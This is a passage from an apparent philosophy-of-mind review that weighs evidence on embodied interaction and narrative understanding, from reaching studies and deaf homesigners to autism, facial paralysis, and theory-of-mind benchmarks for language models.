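Michael and Overgaard (2012), in *Interaction and social cognition*, reply that the interaction was scaffolding that simplified each participant's task, much as electric shocks would in their later example. De Jaegher and her co-authors could answer that the shocks would come from outside, whereas the participants' own efforts to find each other kept bringing them together. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that either participant understood the other any better.

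The argument is partly about what needs explaining. To explain why 66% of the clicks followed contact with the partner, you have to describe the pair, but you can explain why someone clicked after a particular series of touches by describing what she felt and the rule she was following. Herschbach favours mechanistic explanations, which account for something by its parts and how they work together, and he presents them as an alternative to enactivism, De Jaegher and Di Paolo's tradition. But *Enactive Mechanistic Explanation of Social Cognition* argues that enactivists have no good reason to reject such explanations. A pair of people can be a mechanism for finding each other, and each of them can contain a mechanism for deciding when to click. On this view, interaction is a constituent of the pair's success but need not be one of either person's judgement.

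The team version comes closer to what De Jaegher and her co-authors need, because the players' own judgements and experiences varied with how well they interacted. But we would expect this whether the interaction was part of a player's recognition of her partner or only provided the evidence for it, because in both cases she would do worse if the exchange broke down.

It is also unclear how much these players understood about each other. A simple computer program that turned back whenever it touched something would probably keep a player in the same sort of exchange, and the player might click on it as readily as on a person. The experiments show that live interaction can help adults detect something that responds to them, but don't test whether it helps them recognise feelings or intentions.

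### Intentions in a reaching hand

Experiments on reaching and grasping are a more direct test of Gallagher and Varga's claim that some intentions are visible in movement. In 2008, the psychologist Cristina Becchio and her colleagues reported that people reached for a wooden block differently when they were going to cooperate with someone than when they were going to compete.

In 2016, Andrea Cavallo, Becchio and colleagues asked people to pick up a bottle, either to pour from it or to drink from it, and recorded their hand movements. They then showed other people clips that ended when the hand reached the bottle, and asked whether the person was going to pour or drink. Observers answered correctly more often than chance, and did better when the features of the movement that distinguished the two intentions were more pronounced.

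However, the observers used only some of the features that distinguished the movements. Researchers in this field separate encoding, the information that a movement carries about an intention, from readout, how an observer uses the movement to judge the intention. Suppose people raise their wrists slightly higher when they are about to pour. You might not notice the difference, or you might notice it and wrongly take it as a sign that they are about to drink. Either way, the intention would visibly change the movement, but you would not see what the person intended.

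In 2013, Katherine Naish and colleagues found that people's movements and muscle activity differed before they grasped an object, depending on whether they were going to eat it or put it somewhere else. Observers could not predict which action would follow until after the grasp was complete. The observers either could not see the earlier differences or did not know how to use them.

In 2020, Jean-François Patri, Cavallo, Becchio and colleagues studied readout by temporarily disrupting brain activity with magnetic pulses. When they disrupted part of the left inferior parietal lobule, a region towards the back of the brain, observers became worse at judging what a person was going to do with an object. The observers judged how high the person's wrist rose about as well as before. Their answers about intentions still depended on the movement, but they made poorer use of the features that carried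 information about the intention.

A theory theorist could say that the observers still saw the movement but had got worse at inferring the intention from it. Gallagher could reply that recognising an intention is part of seeing the action, and that the pulses had impaired this part of perception. The experiment is consistent with both views, but it shows that a person can see a movement well enough to judge its height and still have trouble recognising the intention.

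These tasks are also easier than most everyday cases, because the observers knew there were only two possible answers. Someone who reaches for a bottle at a party might be about to drink, pour, read the label or clear the table. Even when you can tell she means to pour, you may not know why. The philosopher Pierre Jacob and the neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod made this point with the story of Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde. Jekyll and Hyde are the same man and might make the same cut with a scalpel, but Jekyll would do it to cure the patient and Hyde to enjoy the patient's pain.

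The observers in these experiments watched other people without interacting with them. Their successes support the claim that we can see some intentions, but count against the stronger claim that we have to be interacting with someone to see theirs.

### Live and recorded partners

Some neuroscientists think that studies of observers miss much of what happens when people meet. *Toward a second person neuroscience* starts from the premise that social cognition is fundamentally different when we interact with others than when we merely observe them. It also criticises theories of social perception as "spectator theories". Overgaard and Krueger (2013), in *Social perception and “spectator theories” of other minds*, object that proponents of these theories already give interaction a crucial role.

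The brain seems to respond differently to someone who is addressing you. In a study by Kristian Tylén and colleagues that Wiltshire and colleagues describe, people watched videos of someone either handling an object or showing it to the viewer. The two kinds of video activated different brain regions. But because they were recordings, the viewers weren't interacting with the person on screen. Wiltshire and colleagues note that most brain research on social interaction has this limitation.

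In 2010, Elizabeth Redcay and colleagues made a closer comparison, in which people in a brain scanner interacted with an experimenter over a live video link and also watched recordings of the experimenter. The live exchange produced more activity in regions associated with social understanding and with reward. This result was hard to interpret because the extra activity could have come from the partner's responses, from knowing that she was there, from enjoying her company, or from paying closer attention to her.

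Katherine Rice and Redcay tested one of these factors separately in 2016. People in a scanner listened to short descriptions that did not mention anyone's thoughts or feelings. They believed that a person was reading some of the descriptions to them live and that the others were recordings, but all were recordings, and the researchers had matched the two sets in content and voice. Believing that the speaker was live increased activity in regions that each listener also used in a separate task about other people's mental states. Activity in regions associated with attention or reward did not differ significantly.

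This result is awkward for Gallagher's view that we seldom need to work out what is in other people's minds when we interact with them. The listeners' task did not require them to think about the speaker's mind, yet the brain regions they used for such thinking became more active when they believed she was there. Gallagher could reply that these regions may do other things, such as preparing us to respond to someone, so activity in them does not show that a person is making inferences. The speaker also never responded to the listeners, so the study does not show what happens when two people adjust to each other.

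## Evidence from people who lack part of the usual contact

The adults in those experiments had all had ordinary contact with other people throughout their lives. Their embodied base and their ability to explain reasons had developed together, so their results could not show whether a person can have one without the other. People who have missed part of the usual contact come closer to providing a test. Many deaf people grow up with little conversation, people blind from birth never see a smile, and people with facial paralysis cannot smile back. None of these groups lacks the whole base, so each can show only whether people can do without part of it.

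### Deaf children with deaf or hearing parents

A deaf baby can watch her mother's face, play with her, follow her gaze and point at things, but she cannot hear her mother's voice, and unless her family signs, she also misses conversation and most stories. Begby (2023) notes in *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects* that about 90% of deaf children have hearing parents, who very rarely already know a sign language.

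In 1995, Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal gave a version of the Sally-Anne test to 26 deaf children from hearing families. The children were 8 to 13 years old, but only 35% passed. By 2000, Peterson and Siegal could point to eleven further studies with similar results.

Brenda Schick and colleagues showed in 2007 that deafness itself was not the cause. They tested 176 deaf children aged about 4 to 8, some with deaf parents and some with hearing parents, and 42 hearing children. The deaf children of deaf parents did as well as hearing children of the same age. Those with hearing parents were well behind, whether they used American Sign Language or spoken English. Gallagher counts a baby's response to her mother's voice as part of primary intersubjectivity, but the deaf children of deaf parents matched the hearing children without it.

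The deaf children who did best in Schick's study knew more words and better understood sentences with one clause inside another, such as "he thinks that the ball is in the box". This was true even for tests that required very little language. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* concludes that children need language to develop an understanding of false belief, not just to follow the instructions. That seems likely, but children with large vocabularies have usually also had more conversations about people, which may be what helps.

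Deaf children of hearing parents may also miss some of the embodied base. A hearing toddler can look at a duck while her mother talks about it, but a deaf toddler has to look away from the duck to see her mother's hands. Deaf parents tend to be better than hearing parents at waiting for her to look up. Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, cite research suggesting that deaf infants have difficulty with false belief as early as 17 months, long before they could have been told many stories. Tests that rely on where infants look have proved unreliable, so this finding needs to be replicated. But it means Schick's comparison may not isolate the effect of language as well as it appears to.

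Growing up with sign language may not remove every difference either. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*, a review, describes a study in which deaf young adults did worse than hearing ones on harder tests, such as understanding sarcasm. The few who had signed from birth did no better than the other deaf participants. According to the review, the tests were probably in a written language such as English, which could have put deaf people at a disadvantage.

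### A new language in Nicaragua

Until the late 1970s, Nicaragua had no schools for deaf children, and most of them grew up without language. In 1977, the authorities began sending deaf children to a school in Managua that taught lip-reading and finger-spelled Spanish. The lessons failed, but the children invented their own sign language in the playground. Younger children learned it from this first cohort and made it richer. The early version had few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing, and people who learned that version as children often did not pick up later additions. So the first cohort had the embodied base, plenty of friends and a shared language, but little of the vocabulary of folk psychology.

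In *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, Pyers and Senghas (2009) tested the two generations with a picture story. In the version that Scientific American describes, two boys put a toy under a bed, one of them leaves, and the other moves it. The participant then chooses a final picture, in which the first boy looks either under the bed or in the new place. In 2001, eight signers from the first cohort averaged 0.5, while ten younger signers from the second cohort averaged 3.8. Over the next two years, signers whose language developed also improved on the test.

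Pyers and Senghas conclude that learning language contributes something that social experience alone does not. The comparison between cohorts supports this, because the older signers had more social experience and did worse. The first cohort's improvement over time is weaker evidence, because if its members had started to spend more time with younger signers, they could have learned new words and practised thinking about mistaken people on the same occasions. Gagne and Coppola also retested five first-cohort signers on another false-belief test they had taken ten years earlier, and found no improvement.

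Morgan and Kegl (2006), in *Nicaraguan Sign Language and Theory of Mind*, came closer to testing narrative competence. They worked with 22 deaf people in Bluefields, Nicaragua, who had all learned to sign at school, half by the age of 10 and half between 12 and 33. In their false-belief test, a boy who is fishing has hooked something behind the reeds. The participant lifts a flap and sees that it is an old boot, then chooses a picture to go in the boy's thought bubble. Ten of the eleven early learners passed, but only four of the eleven late learners did.

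The participants also watched a short silent cartoon and retold it to a fluent signer. In the cartoon, a rich woman drops a bundle of banknotes and Mr Koumal sees it fall. A devil imagines spending the money, an angel thinks of returning it for a reward, and a beggar finally takes it without Mr Koumal noticing. Morgan and Kegl counted how many of eight mental states each person mentioned, including the devil's desire and Mr Koumal's doubt. They accepted facial expressions and gestures as well as signs, if the person was not simply copying the cartoon. Early learners mentioned 6.55 on average and late learners 5.64, but the difference was not significant.

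Five of the eight people who failed the false-belief test mentioned six or seven of the eight mental states. One of them, who first learned to sign at 33, mentioned seven. Two children aged 8 and 9 passed the test but mentioned only three. Hutto warned that a child can pass a false-belief test without understanding reasons. These results suggest that someone can also fail one while understanding quite a lot about why people act. However, those who failed often left out the woman's ignorance of her loss and the beggar's deception, the parts of the story in which somebody is wrong or unaware. They might have followed the story of the stolen clock up to the point where it depends on a misunderstanding.

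Retelling a cartoon is also easier than working out why someone did something. The devil and the angel display Mr Koumal's motives, and a person could describe the two figures without seeing how those motives lead him to act. All the participants had a language by this time, so the results are evidence about learning a language late rather than about never having one.

### Adults who invented their own signs

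Some deaf people in Nicaragua never join a signing community and communicate with their hearing relatives through homesign, a system of gestures they have largely invented themselves. Gagne and Coppola tested four homesigners aged 26 to 35. These adults live among family and friends and get on well with strangers. They have years of practice watching and interacting with people, but no one else fully shares their system of gestures, and they have had little or no schooling.

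Gagne and Coppola compared them with six first-cohort signers, who had a language and an education, and eight hearing adults who spoke Spanish but had little schooling. To avoid relying on words, they let each participant experience a false belief before predicting someone else's. In one test, the participant chose the best of three plates of cookies and found that the fullest plate held convincing fakes. In the other, the participant matched a matchbox with either a candle or some cigarettes, then opened it and found a key. A newcomer then faced the same choices, and the participant earned a small sum for each correct prediction.

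| Group | Passed the cookie test | Passed the matchbox test |
|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| First-cohort signers | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Unschooled hearing adults | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The homesigners did much better on other tasks. When they and the experimenter looked at opposite sides of a card, they knew which picture she could see. They also knew that a photograph of a toy duck would still show the duck after a truck replaced it. Once the newcomer had discovered the fake cookies, they correctly predicted that she would change her mind. They could tell what another person saw and what she would do when she knew the facts, but not what she would do when she was mistaken.

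Begby thinks the test was at fault. The hearing adults had ordinary jobs and social lives, yet half of them failed a test he would expect a five-year-old to pass. If the test gives the wrong result for them, he argues, we should not trust it for the homesigners. Gagne and Coppola point out that nobody who failed was guessing. They all predicted that the newcomer would choose what they themselves knew to be right, the plate with the most real cookies or the lock that went with the key. This does not show that they misunderstood the newcomer. People with little experience of tests might have thought they were supposed to give the correct answer, even after the practice trials with stickers.

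The groups were also very small. Four of the twelve homesigners and hearing adults passed the cookie test, and all four were hearing. If the two groups were equally likely to pass, all four passes would still fall among the hearing adults about 14% of the time. A larger study offers only partial support. Gagne, Goico and colleagues (2018), in *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not*, tested 35 deaf people in Peru, aged 6 to 22, with up to 16 years' experience of language. Thirty-four passed the photograph test, but only seven passed the cookie test and eleven the matchbox test. Participants who were older and had used language for longer were more likely to pass the cookie test, but experience of language did not predict who would pass the matchbox test.

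Begby's other argument is that nobody could communicate as homesigners do without some idea of what other people know. Homesigners make sure that someone is looking before they gesture, take turns, and repeat or change a gesture that was not understood. Begby also accuses psychologists of inconsistency, because they call theory of mind vital to everyday life and then report that people who lack it have normal social lives.

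Gallagher can answer this objection because he never thought that everyday life depended on attributing beliefs. He would expect homesigners to be able to catch someone's eye and notice a puzzled face. If they can't predict what a mistaken person will do, they are good evidence that the embodied base can support a full social life without that ability. They would also show that the base isn't enough to produce the ability, even after many years spent with others. Gallagher and Hutto could accept this, since they think children learn about belief in conversation.

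If Begby is right about the test, the homesigners may understand false belief after all, and this evidence no longer holds. Nobody has settled this by recording where they look when they expect a mistaken person to act. Asking them, in their own gestures, why someone had done something odd would be even more useful. But their answers could not show that anyone can explain reasons without the base, because the homesigners have most of it.

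### Blindness

Blind children lack a different part of the usual contact. They can hear voices, feel touch and take part in conversations, but a child blind from birth has never seen a frown or followed anyone's gaze. She and her mother have to share attention to a toy by feeling it, listening to it or talking about it.

In the 1990s, several studies found that blind children passed false-belief tests late. Maggie Minter, Peter Hobson and Martin Bishop reported in 1998 that blind children had more difficulty than sighted children of similar verbal ability. Some researchers estimated the delay at four years or more and compared it with autism. Michael Brambring and Doreen Asbrock suspected that the tests were partly responsible, because they often relied on things sighted children learn by looking. In 2010, they used tests based on touch and sound instead and found a delay of about a year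 and a half. Blind children therefore seem to learn about belief, but somewhat later than sighted children.

In 2009, Marina Bedny, Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Rebecca Saxe scanned the brains of a small group of adults, blind from birth, as they listened to stories. Stories about people's beliefs produced more activity than stories about physical representations, such as photographs, in the same regions as in sighted people, including the area where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. In other stories, a character learned something by seeing or hearing it. The blind listeners' brains responded much as sighted people's did, even when the character had learned it by sight.

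Bedny and her colleagues show that people can develop a typical brain network for thinking about minds without having seen anyone's face, although the location of brain activity can't show how well someone understands a story. The researchers conclude that this development depends partly on innate factors and partly on experience not tied to any one sense. Gallagher could agree about the experience, because a baby who plays with her mother through touch and voice is still interacting with her.

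Evidence from blind people also bears on semantic dependence, the claim that mental words get their meaning from the base. In their 1985 book *Language and Experience*, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described Kelli, a blind girl who explored an object with her hands when told to look at it. But she understood that other people saw with their eyes, and that her mother could not see an object when something blocked her view. In 2019, Bedny and colleagues asked blind and sighted adults to judge how similar pairs of verbs were, including verbs of seeing such as "peek" and "stare". The two groups gave very similar answers.

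A person who has never seen can learn a great deal about what "see" means, though she may understand seeing partly by comparing it with touching and hearing. She has also felt sad and wanted things, so her understanding of "see" does not show that someone without those experiences could learn "sad" or "want" from language alone.

### Autism

Autistic children usually have parents who smile at them, talk to them and share toys with them, but Gallagher claims that the children engage in these exchanges differently from the start. He developed this claim in *Understanding Interpersonal Problems in Autism* (2004), arguing against the view that autistic people lack a theory of mind. The best-known evidence for that view came from Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Uta Frith in 1985. Begby reports that only 20% of the autistic children they tested, whose average age was nearly 12, passed the Sally-Anne test,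 compared with 86% of children with Down's syndrome and 85% of typically developing children aged about four and a half.

Gallagher objected that this theory places the difficulty too late in the child's life. Differences in how autistic children move, look and respond often appear well before any child can pass a false-belief test. Some autistic people also pass the tests and still have trouble interacting with other people. Gallagher thinks autistic people have difficulty with primary intersubjectivity, and that some of them make up for it by theorising. His example is the scientist Temple Grandin, who has described working out what people are doing by collecting observations about them, like an anthropologist on Mars.

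Gallagher later connected this account with a study by Elizabeth Torres, in which the movements of autistic people up to the age of 25 varied in ways typical of much younger children. He suggests that autistic people receive unreliable feedback from their own bodies, and so find it hard to pick up small changes in other people's faces and actions during a live exchange. Torres did not measure how well the participants understood other people, so the link between their movement and their social understanding is Gallagher's inference.

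If he is right about Grandin, his own example is a problem for the strongest claims about the embodied base. She can explain other people's reasons, apparently without much help from the abilities he thinks the rest of us rely on. He could reply that she finds it slow and tiring, and that her explanations are less reliable than they would be if she had those abilities in full. The base would then be a contextual factor, which helps people explain reasons but isn't necessary for it.

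Atsushi Senju, Victoria Southgate, Sarah White and Frith seemed to find a similar split in 2009. They tested 19 adults with Asperger syndrome, then a separate diagnosis, and 17 non-autistic adults. Both groups could answer standard questions about false beliefs. They then watched a film in which a ball disappeared from the box where an actor had last seen it, without her noticing. The non-autistic adults tended to look towards that box before she reached for the ball, but the autistic adults did not. Senju and colleagues concluded that autistic adults can reason about false beliefs when asked but do not take account of them spontaneously.

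This looks like narrative competence without the usual quick social responses, though the questions covered only false belief. However, the method came from infant research that other laboratories have since struggled to replicate, sometimes even with non-autistic adults. Tobias Schuwerk and colleagues reported in 2015 that the difference between autistic and non-autistic adults disappeared once participants had seen how the scene ended.

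Morton Ann Gernsbacher and Melanie Yergeau reject the claim that autistic people lack a theory of mind. In a 2019 review, they argued that many of the original findings had failed to replicate, and that different tests of theory of mind often do not agree or predict social behavior. They also pointed out that many autistic people pass these tests, while many people who are not autistic, such as deaf children, fail them. The Transmitter's *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind* also distinguishes deaf adults who fail for lack of language from autistic people, but it holds that autistic people have a deeper difficulty.

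Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, argued in 2012 that misunderstandings between autistic and non-autistic people are a "double empathy problem". Researchers usually blame the autistic person, but each may be equally bad at understanding the other. In 2016, Elizabeth Sheppard and colleagues filmed autistic and non-autistic people reacting to events such as a joke or a compliment. Non-autistic viewers were worse at telling what had happened when the person filmed was autistic. If anger and amusement are visible in a person's behaviour, as Gallagher says, they may be visible only to people used to that way of expressing them.

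Researchers have also tested whether autistic people communicate better with each other than with non-autistic people. In a 2020 study, Catherine Crompton and colleagues asked 72 people to pass a story along chains of eight. Chains of autistic people kept as many details as chains of non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost more, as Milton would have predicted. But when Crompton and colleagues repeated the study with 311 people, they found no significant difference between the three kinds of chain. These results, published in 2025, count against the idea that autistic people are poor at passing on a story, but they do not confirm that mixed chains do worse.

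Milton's view makes autism a much less useful test of whether narrative understanding depends on primary intersubjectivity. If autistic adults' primary intersubjectivity works well with suitable partners, they do not show that people can explain reasons without it. They could show this only if Gallagher is right that it is impaired.

### Facial paralysis

People with Möbius syndrome are born unable to move most of their face. They can see other people's expressions, hear their voices and learn to speak, but they cannot smile back. Much of what Gallagher describes as primary intersubjectivity is a two-way exchange of expressions, and their side of it is missing.

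In *Gestural Coupling and Social Cognition* (2012), Joel Krueger and John Michael distinguish two views about the bodily coordination between people who are interacting. On the strong view, this coordination can replace thinking about other people's minds. On the moderate view, it works together with such thinking, which developed partly to make use of it. Krueger and Michael argue that if the strong view were true, people who lack a main channel of coordination would have severe problems understanding others, and that people with Möbius syndrome do not have such problems.

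They do have difficulties. Other people may take a still face for boredom or unfriendliness, and some people with the syndrome say their own emotions feel weaker. Many learn to express themselves in other ways, such as by gesturing more, changing their tone of voice or saying how they feel. A man who can't smile at a friend's joke might slap the table and laugh loudly. Krueger and Michael think this supports the moderate view, because he has to think about what his friend can and can't tell from his face, and choose a gesture to make up for it.

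Gallagher could reply that a slap on the table is as bodily as a smile, and that the man is taking part in the same exchange by other means. This is a fair answer, but it means that facial expression is replaceable. It also makes the theory harder to test, because people with nearly any disability find some way to respond to others.

Möbius syndrome also provides evidence about whether we recognise expressions by imitating them. In 2010, Kathleen Bogart and David Matsumoto compared 37 people with the syndrome with 37 people without it, and found no difference in how well they recognised emotions in photographs. In 2013, Sarah Bate and colleagues found that five of six people with the syndrome had trouble recognising expressions. But five of the six also had trouble recognising people or objects, or more general problems with vision, so their facial paralysis may not have been the cause. These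 results are more awkward for simulation theorists who think recognition depends on imitation than for Gallagher, who thinks we can see an emotion without reproducing it.

### Isolation and deprivation

Gallagher uses solitary confinement to support his claim that adults still need the embodied base. Prisoners in isolation may have had every kind of ordinary contact before losing nearly all of it. Gallagher cites a study of 100 inmates at Pelican Bay prison in California, in which 91% suffered from anxiety and 77% from chronic depression. Other prisoners said that the walls seemed to bulge and that they feared they would not get lost memories back.

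Gallagher argues that isolation also damages a person's ability to tell his own story, because an isolated prisoner has few events to describe and few people to tell about them. Isolated prisoners also report losing track of time, confusing their own pain with other people's, forgetting things and struggling to concentrate. According to Gallagher, these symptoms threaten all the main abilities that self-narrative requires, from putting events in order to reflecting on what they mean.

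This is roughly what we would expect if contact with others maintains narrative competence in adults. But isolated prisoners also lose exercise, variety, conversation and control over their lives, and any of these losses could impair memory and concentration. Prisons may also be more likely to isolate people who are already unwell. These reports describe symptoms, and nobody in them asked the prisoners to explain another person's reasons. One man told a psychiatrist that he had come to a psychological standstill and not spoken for 15 days. By then, at least, he could give a clear account of what had happened.

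A useful study would compare prisoners who could read stories and write letters but saw nobody with prisoners who had regular visits. If the first group remained as good as the second at explaining people's reasons, stories and letters would seem to be enough to maintain that ability in adults.

Children who grew up in Romanian orphanages under the Ceaușescu regime went without bodily contact at a much earlier age. They spent their days in cots, sometimes with a bottle propped up beside them, and carers rarely played with them. Gallagher reports that a small proportion, though far more than expected, developed something resembling autism. Many improved after families adopted them.

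In 2008, Emma Colvert and colleagues gave some of these adopted children, then aged 11, stories in which a character said something that wasn't literally true, and asked them to explain why. They did worse than children adopted within the UK who had not been so deprived. Few studies have asked people who had very little early contact to explain what someone did. The result fits the claim that children need the base to develop narrative competence, but the orphans also lacked toys, talk and stories, and often proper food, so we cannot tell which of these losses mattered.

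### Which kinds of dependence the cases strain

These cases count against any version of developmental dependence that requires a particular sense or kind of expression, because a child can learn about other people's minds without hearing a voice, seeing a face or being able to smile. A defender of developmental dependence should therefore claim only that a child needs some responsive bodily contact, through whichever senses and forms of expression she has. All of these cases are consistent with that claim. Even Helen Keller could see and hear the people around her until she lost both senses at 19 months, and she later learned words from a teacher who spelled them into her hand.

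Enabling dependence, the claim that the base must be working each time, is harder to defend, but only if we accept Gallagher's own account of autistic people such as Grandin. To keep the claim, he would have to say that enough of the base remains in autistic adults. He might well be right, but then he could not also attribute their social difficulties to how much of it is missing.

Evidence from Möbius syndrome rules out the view that exchanging facial expressions is essential to understanding people. It doesn't otherwise count against constitutive dependence, because a man with the syndrome who gestures and laughs is still using primary intersubjectivity, and no one has shown that he stops using it when he explains why his friend told a joke. Similarly, blind people's understanding of "see" is a problem only for the view that you must have had an experience to understand the word for it.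 A defender of semantic dependence can say that mental words as a whole depend on having feelings and sharing them with others, which blind people do as much as anyone.

If the tests are sound, the clearest evidence that people can have the social basis for narrative understanding without the skill itself comes from homesigners, who have a rich social life but apparently can't predict what a mistaken person will do. Nobody has described the opposite case, someone who could explain reasons well but had never had bodily contact with anyone. There may never be such a person, because a child without that contact would have nobody to teach her a language.

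## Tests of AI models with and without perception

A language model trained only on text comes closer than any person could to learning narratives without embodied interaction. According to the narrative-only hypothesis, text can supply narrative competence without that interaction. If so, the model should be able to explain what people do in unfamiliar stories, but do worse where people rely on seeing an expression, timing a response or taking part in an exchange.

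A model can also fail a social test for reasons unrelated to perception. It might lose track of who was in the room or misread the question. Researchers can check whether the text contained everything needed for the right answer and whether a hint in words corrects the mistake. Together, these checks can rule out the simplest explanation, that the model failed because it couldn't see. But neither is conclusive, because someone who has spent years dealing with other people may have learned to make better use of the same text.

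### Following stories

Some of the best evidence that models can explain people's reasons comes from a 2024 study in which James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with 1,907 people on several tests of theory of mind. In one test, a character says something that isn't literally true, and participants have to explain why. Colvert's team had used stories of this kind with the Romanian adoptees. GPT-4's explanations scored higher than the human average.

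GPT-4 did worse than people at recognising when a character had been tactless by accident. It usually got this right when asked which interpretation was more likely, so it seems to have understood the stories but answered too cautiously. But GPT-4 was apparently trained on images as well as text, so its success doesn't show what a model can learn from text alone.

Newer models have largely closed the gap on simple false-belief stories. In 2007, Susan Birch and Paul Bloom told adults about Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container. While she is out, her sister moves it to another container. Adults who knew where the violin had gone sometimes overestimated the chance that Vicki would look there, a bias known as the curse of knowledge. An experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested OpenAI models on versions of this story. When the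 story didn't say where the violin had gone, GPT-4o (2024) put the chance that Vicki would look in the blue container at only 43%. GPT-5 (2025) put it at almost 100% in every condition, and its answers followed the same pattern when the story came with pictures.

Stories about moved objects are so common in the psychological literature that a model could do well on them without being good at stories in general. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test, using questions about what one person thinks another person thinks. Such questions can be much easier than they sound. If Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all watch someone put a cake in a cupboard, anyone who knows where the cake is can answer the four-layer question of where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks it is. The paper reports that only 3 of the 120 four-layer questions in Hi-ToM, an earlier benchmark,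 depended on a separate event for each layer.

They therefore wrote 1,000 questions in which every layer did depend on a separate event, and asked four models to answer them without working through the problem first.

| Model | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 17.0% |
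| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 14.5% |

People, like the models, scored low on these questions. In a small pilot study with three of the stories, participants answered 33.3% of the questions correctly, and only about 9% of those with four or five layers. They couldn't reread the stories, which put them at a disadvantage. Even so, people with a lifetime of bodily contact find these questions hard, so failing them is weak evidence that a model lacks the embodied base.

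You et al. also improved the scores without adding perception. A model reads the story once and lists who saw or heard each event, and who knew that they had. An ordinary computer program then looks up the answer in the list. This raised average accuracy on the questions written as narratives from about 55% with step-by-step reasoning to 76.6%. With GPT-6 Sol, accuracy on five-layer questions rose from 44% to 90%. The models could evidently get most of the necessary information from the text, but often made mistakes when combining it.

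The one-layer questions matter more for narrative competence, because you can explain why someone left a party without going through four people's beliefs about each other. Claude Opus 5.5 got nearly a third of the one-layer questions wrong when it had to answer without reasoning first. Models do better when they can reason first. GPT-6 Sol then answered 94% of the one-layer narrative questions correctly, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 76%. The first prediction of the narrative-only hypothesis is therefore roughly right, but models in 2026 can still get a single person's belief wrong in a complicated story.

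### Using what the character knows

In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tested whether models use what they can say about a character's knowledge to predict and judge the character's actions. In one story, Mary picks up a can of mouldy crisps in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The researchers ask whether Mary is aware of the mould, then whether she will pay for the crisps or report them. Finally, they tell the model that she paid and ask whether that was reasonable.

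The benchmark has 1,147 of these two-sentence stories, set in places such as shops, schools and hospitals. None says outright that the character is unaware of something, so the model has to work out that Mary can't see into the can. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would give a score of 50%.

| Model | What the character knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
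| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

On the last question, three of these models scored well below chance. Like three-year-olds who say Sally will look where the marble really is, they answered using information the character did not have. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. When the researchers told it to think step by step, it gave the same wrong answer, on the grounds that the neighbour would put safety first.

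The question about Mary's decision is somewhat ambiguous, since you could read it as asking whether buying mouldy crisps is a good idea. That might explain some of the lowest scores. But the question about what she will do next doesn't have this ambiguity, and most of the models still did much worse on it than on the question about what she knew.

This is close to what Gallagher might expect from a creature that had learned about people only from stories. It can say what Mary knows when asked, but it doesn't take her point of view unprompted. Senju and colleagues described autistic adults similarly, although that finding has since been questioned.

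The models did better, however, when Gu and colleagues repeated the question about Mary's knowledge, along with the model's own answer, before asking what she would do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on that question, and from 24.9% to 84.1% on whether her action was reasonable. GPT-4o also improved, though it still got more than half of the questions about reasonableness wrong. Because the reminder only repeated a question and the model's own answer, the original mistakes can't have been due to missing information about what Mary could see.

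In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested whether three small open models lack the ability to apply what they know about a character, or have it but often fail to use it. Llama-3.1-8B identified what characters knew 99.4% of the time but correctly predicted their behaviour only 28.9% of the time. A reminder raised the second figure to 63.2%, and adding a little training on related questions raised it to 69.7%.

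With worked examples instead, Llama's behaviour score rose to 66.0%. But its score for judging whether the behaviour was reasonable fell from 26.2% to 14.0%, which suggests that it had not learned to take the character's point of view more generally. Saxena and colleagues conclude that part of the gap can be closed, but don't claim to have ruled out a real limit on what the models can do.

The gap also depends on the test. On OpenToM, another benchmark, it ranged from slightly below zero to 8.5 percentage points, though the two kinds of question there are not as closely matched. Scores vary even for the same model on the same benchmark. Gu and colleagues reported 88.1%, 38.5% and 54.6% for Llama-3.1-8B on the three SimpleToM questions, while Saxena and colleagues reported 99.4%, 28.9% and 26.2%. The form of the question and the scoring method evidently affect scores a lot, so a difference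 of a few points between two models may mean little.

It is unclear whether the leading models of 2026 have closed the gap. GPT-5, the newest model that Gu and colleagues tested, did worse than o1-preview on both of the harder questions. But the improvement from reminders suggests that better prompting or training on text could close much of the gap without giving a model a body or any experience of interaction.

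### Adapting to a partner

In all these tests, the model answers questions about people it never interacts with. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that these tests leave out the more important ability. They distinguish literal theory of mind, predicting what someone will do, from functional theory of mind, adapting your own behaviour to that person.

The first example was a game of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that made the same move in every round. A child would soon learn to play paper against an opponent that always plays rock. The models could predict the opponent's next move, but they still chose rock, paper and scissors about equally often. This is a sensible policy against an opponent who is trying to outguess you, but here it meant losing or drawing most rounds that the models could have won.

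Riemer and colleagues used regret to measure how much this lowered a model's score. If the best possible player would earn r*ₜ in round t and the model earns rₜ, its average regret over T rounds is the sum of r*ₜ − rₜ, divided by T. A win was worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A player who always made the winning move would have a regret of 0, and one who chose at random would have a regret of about 1.

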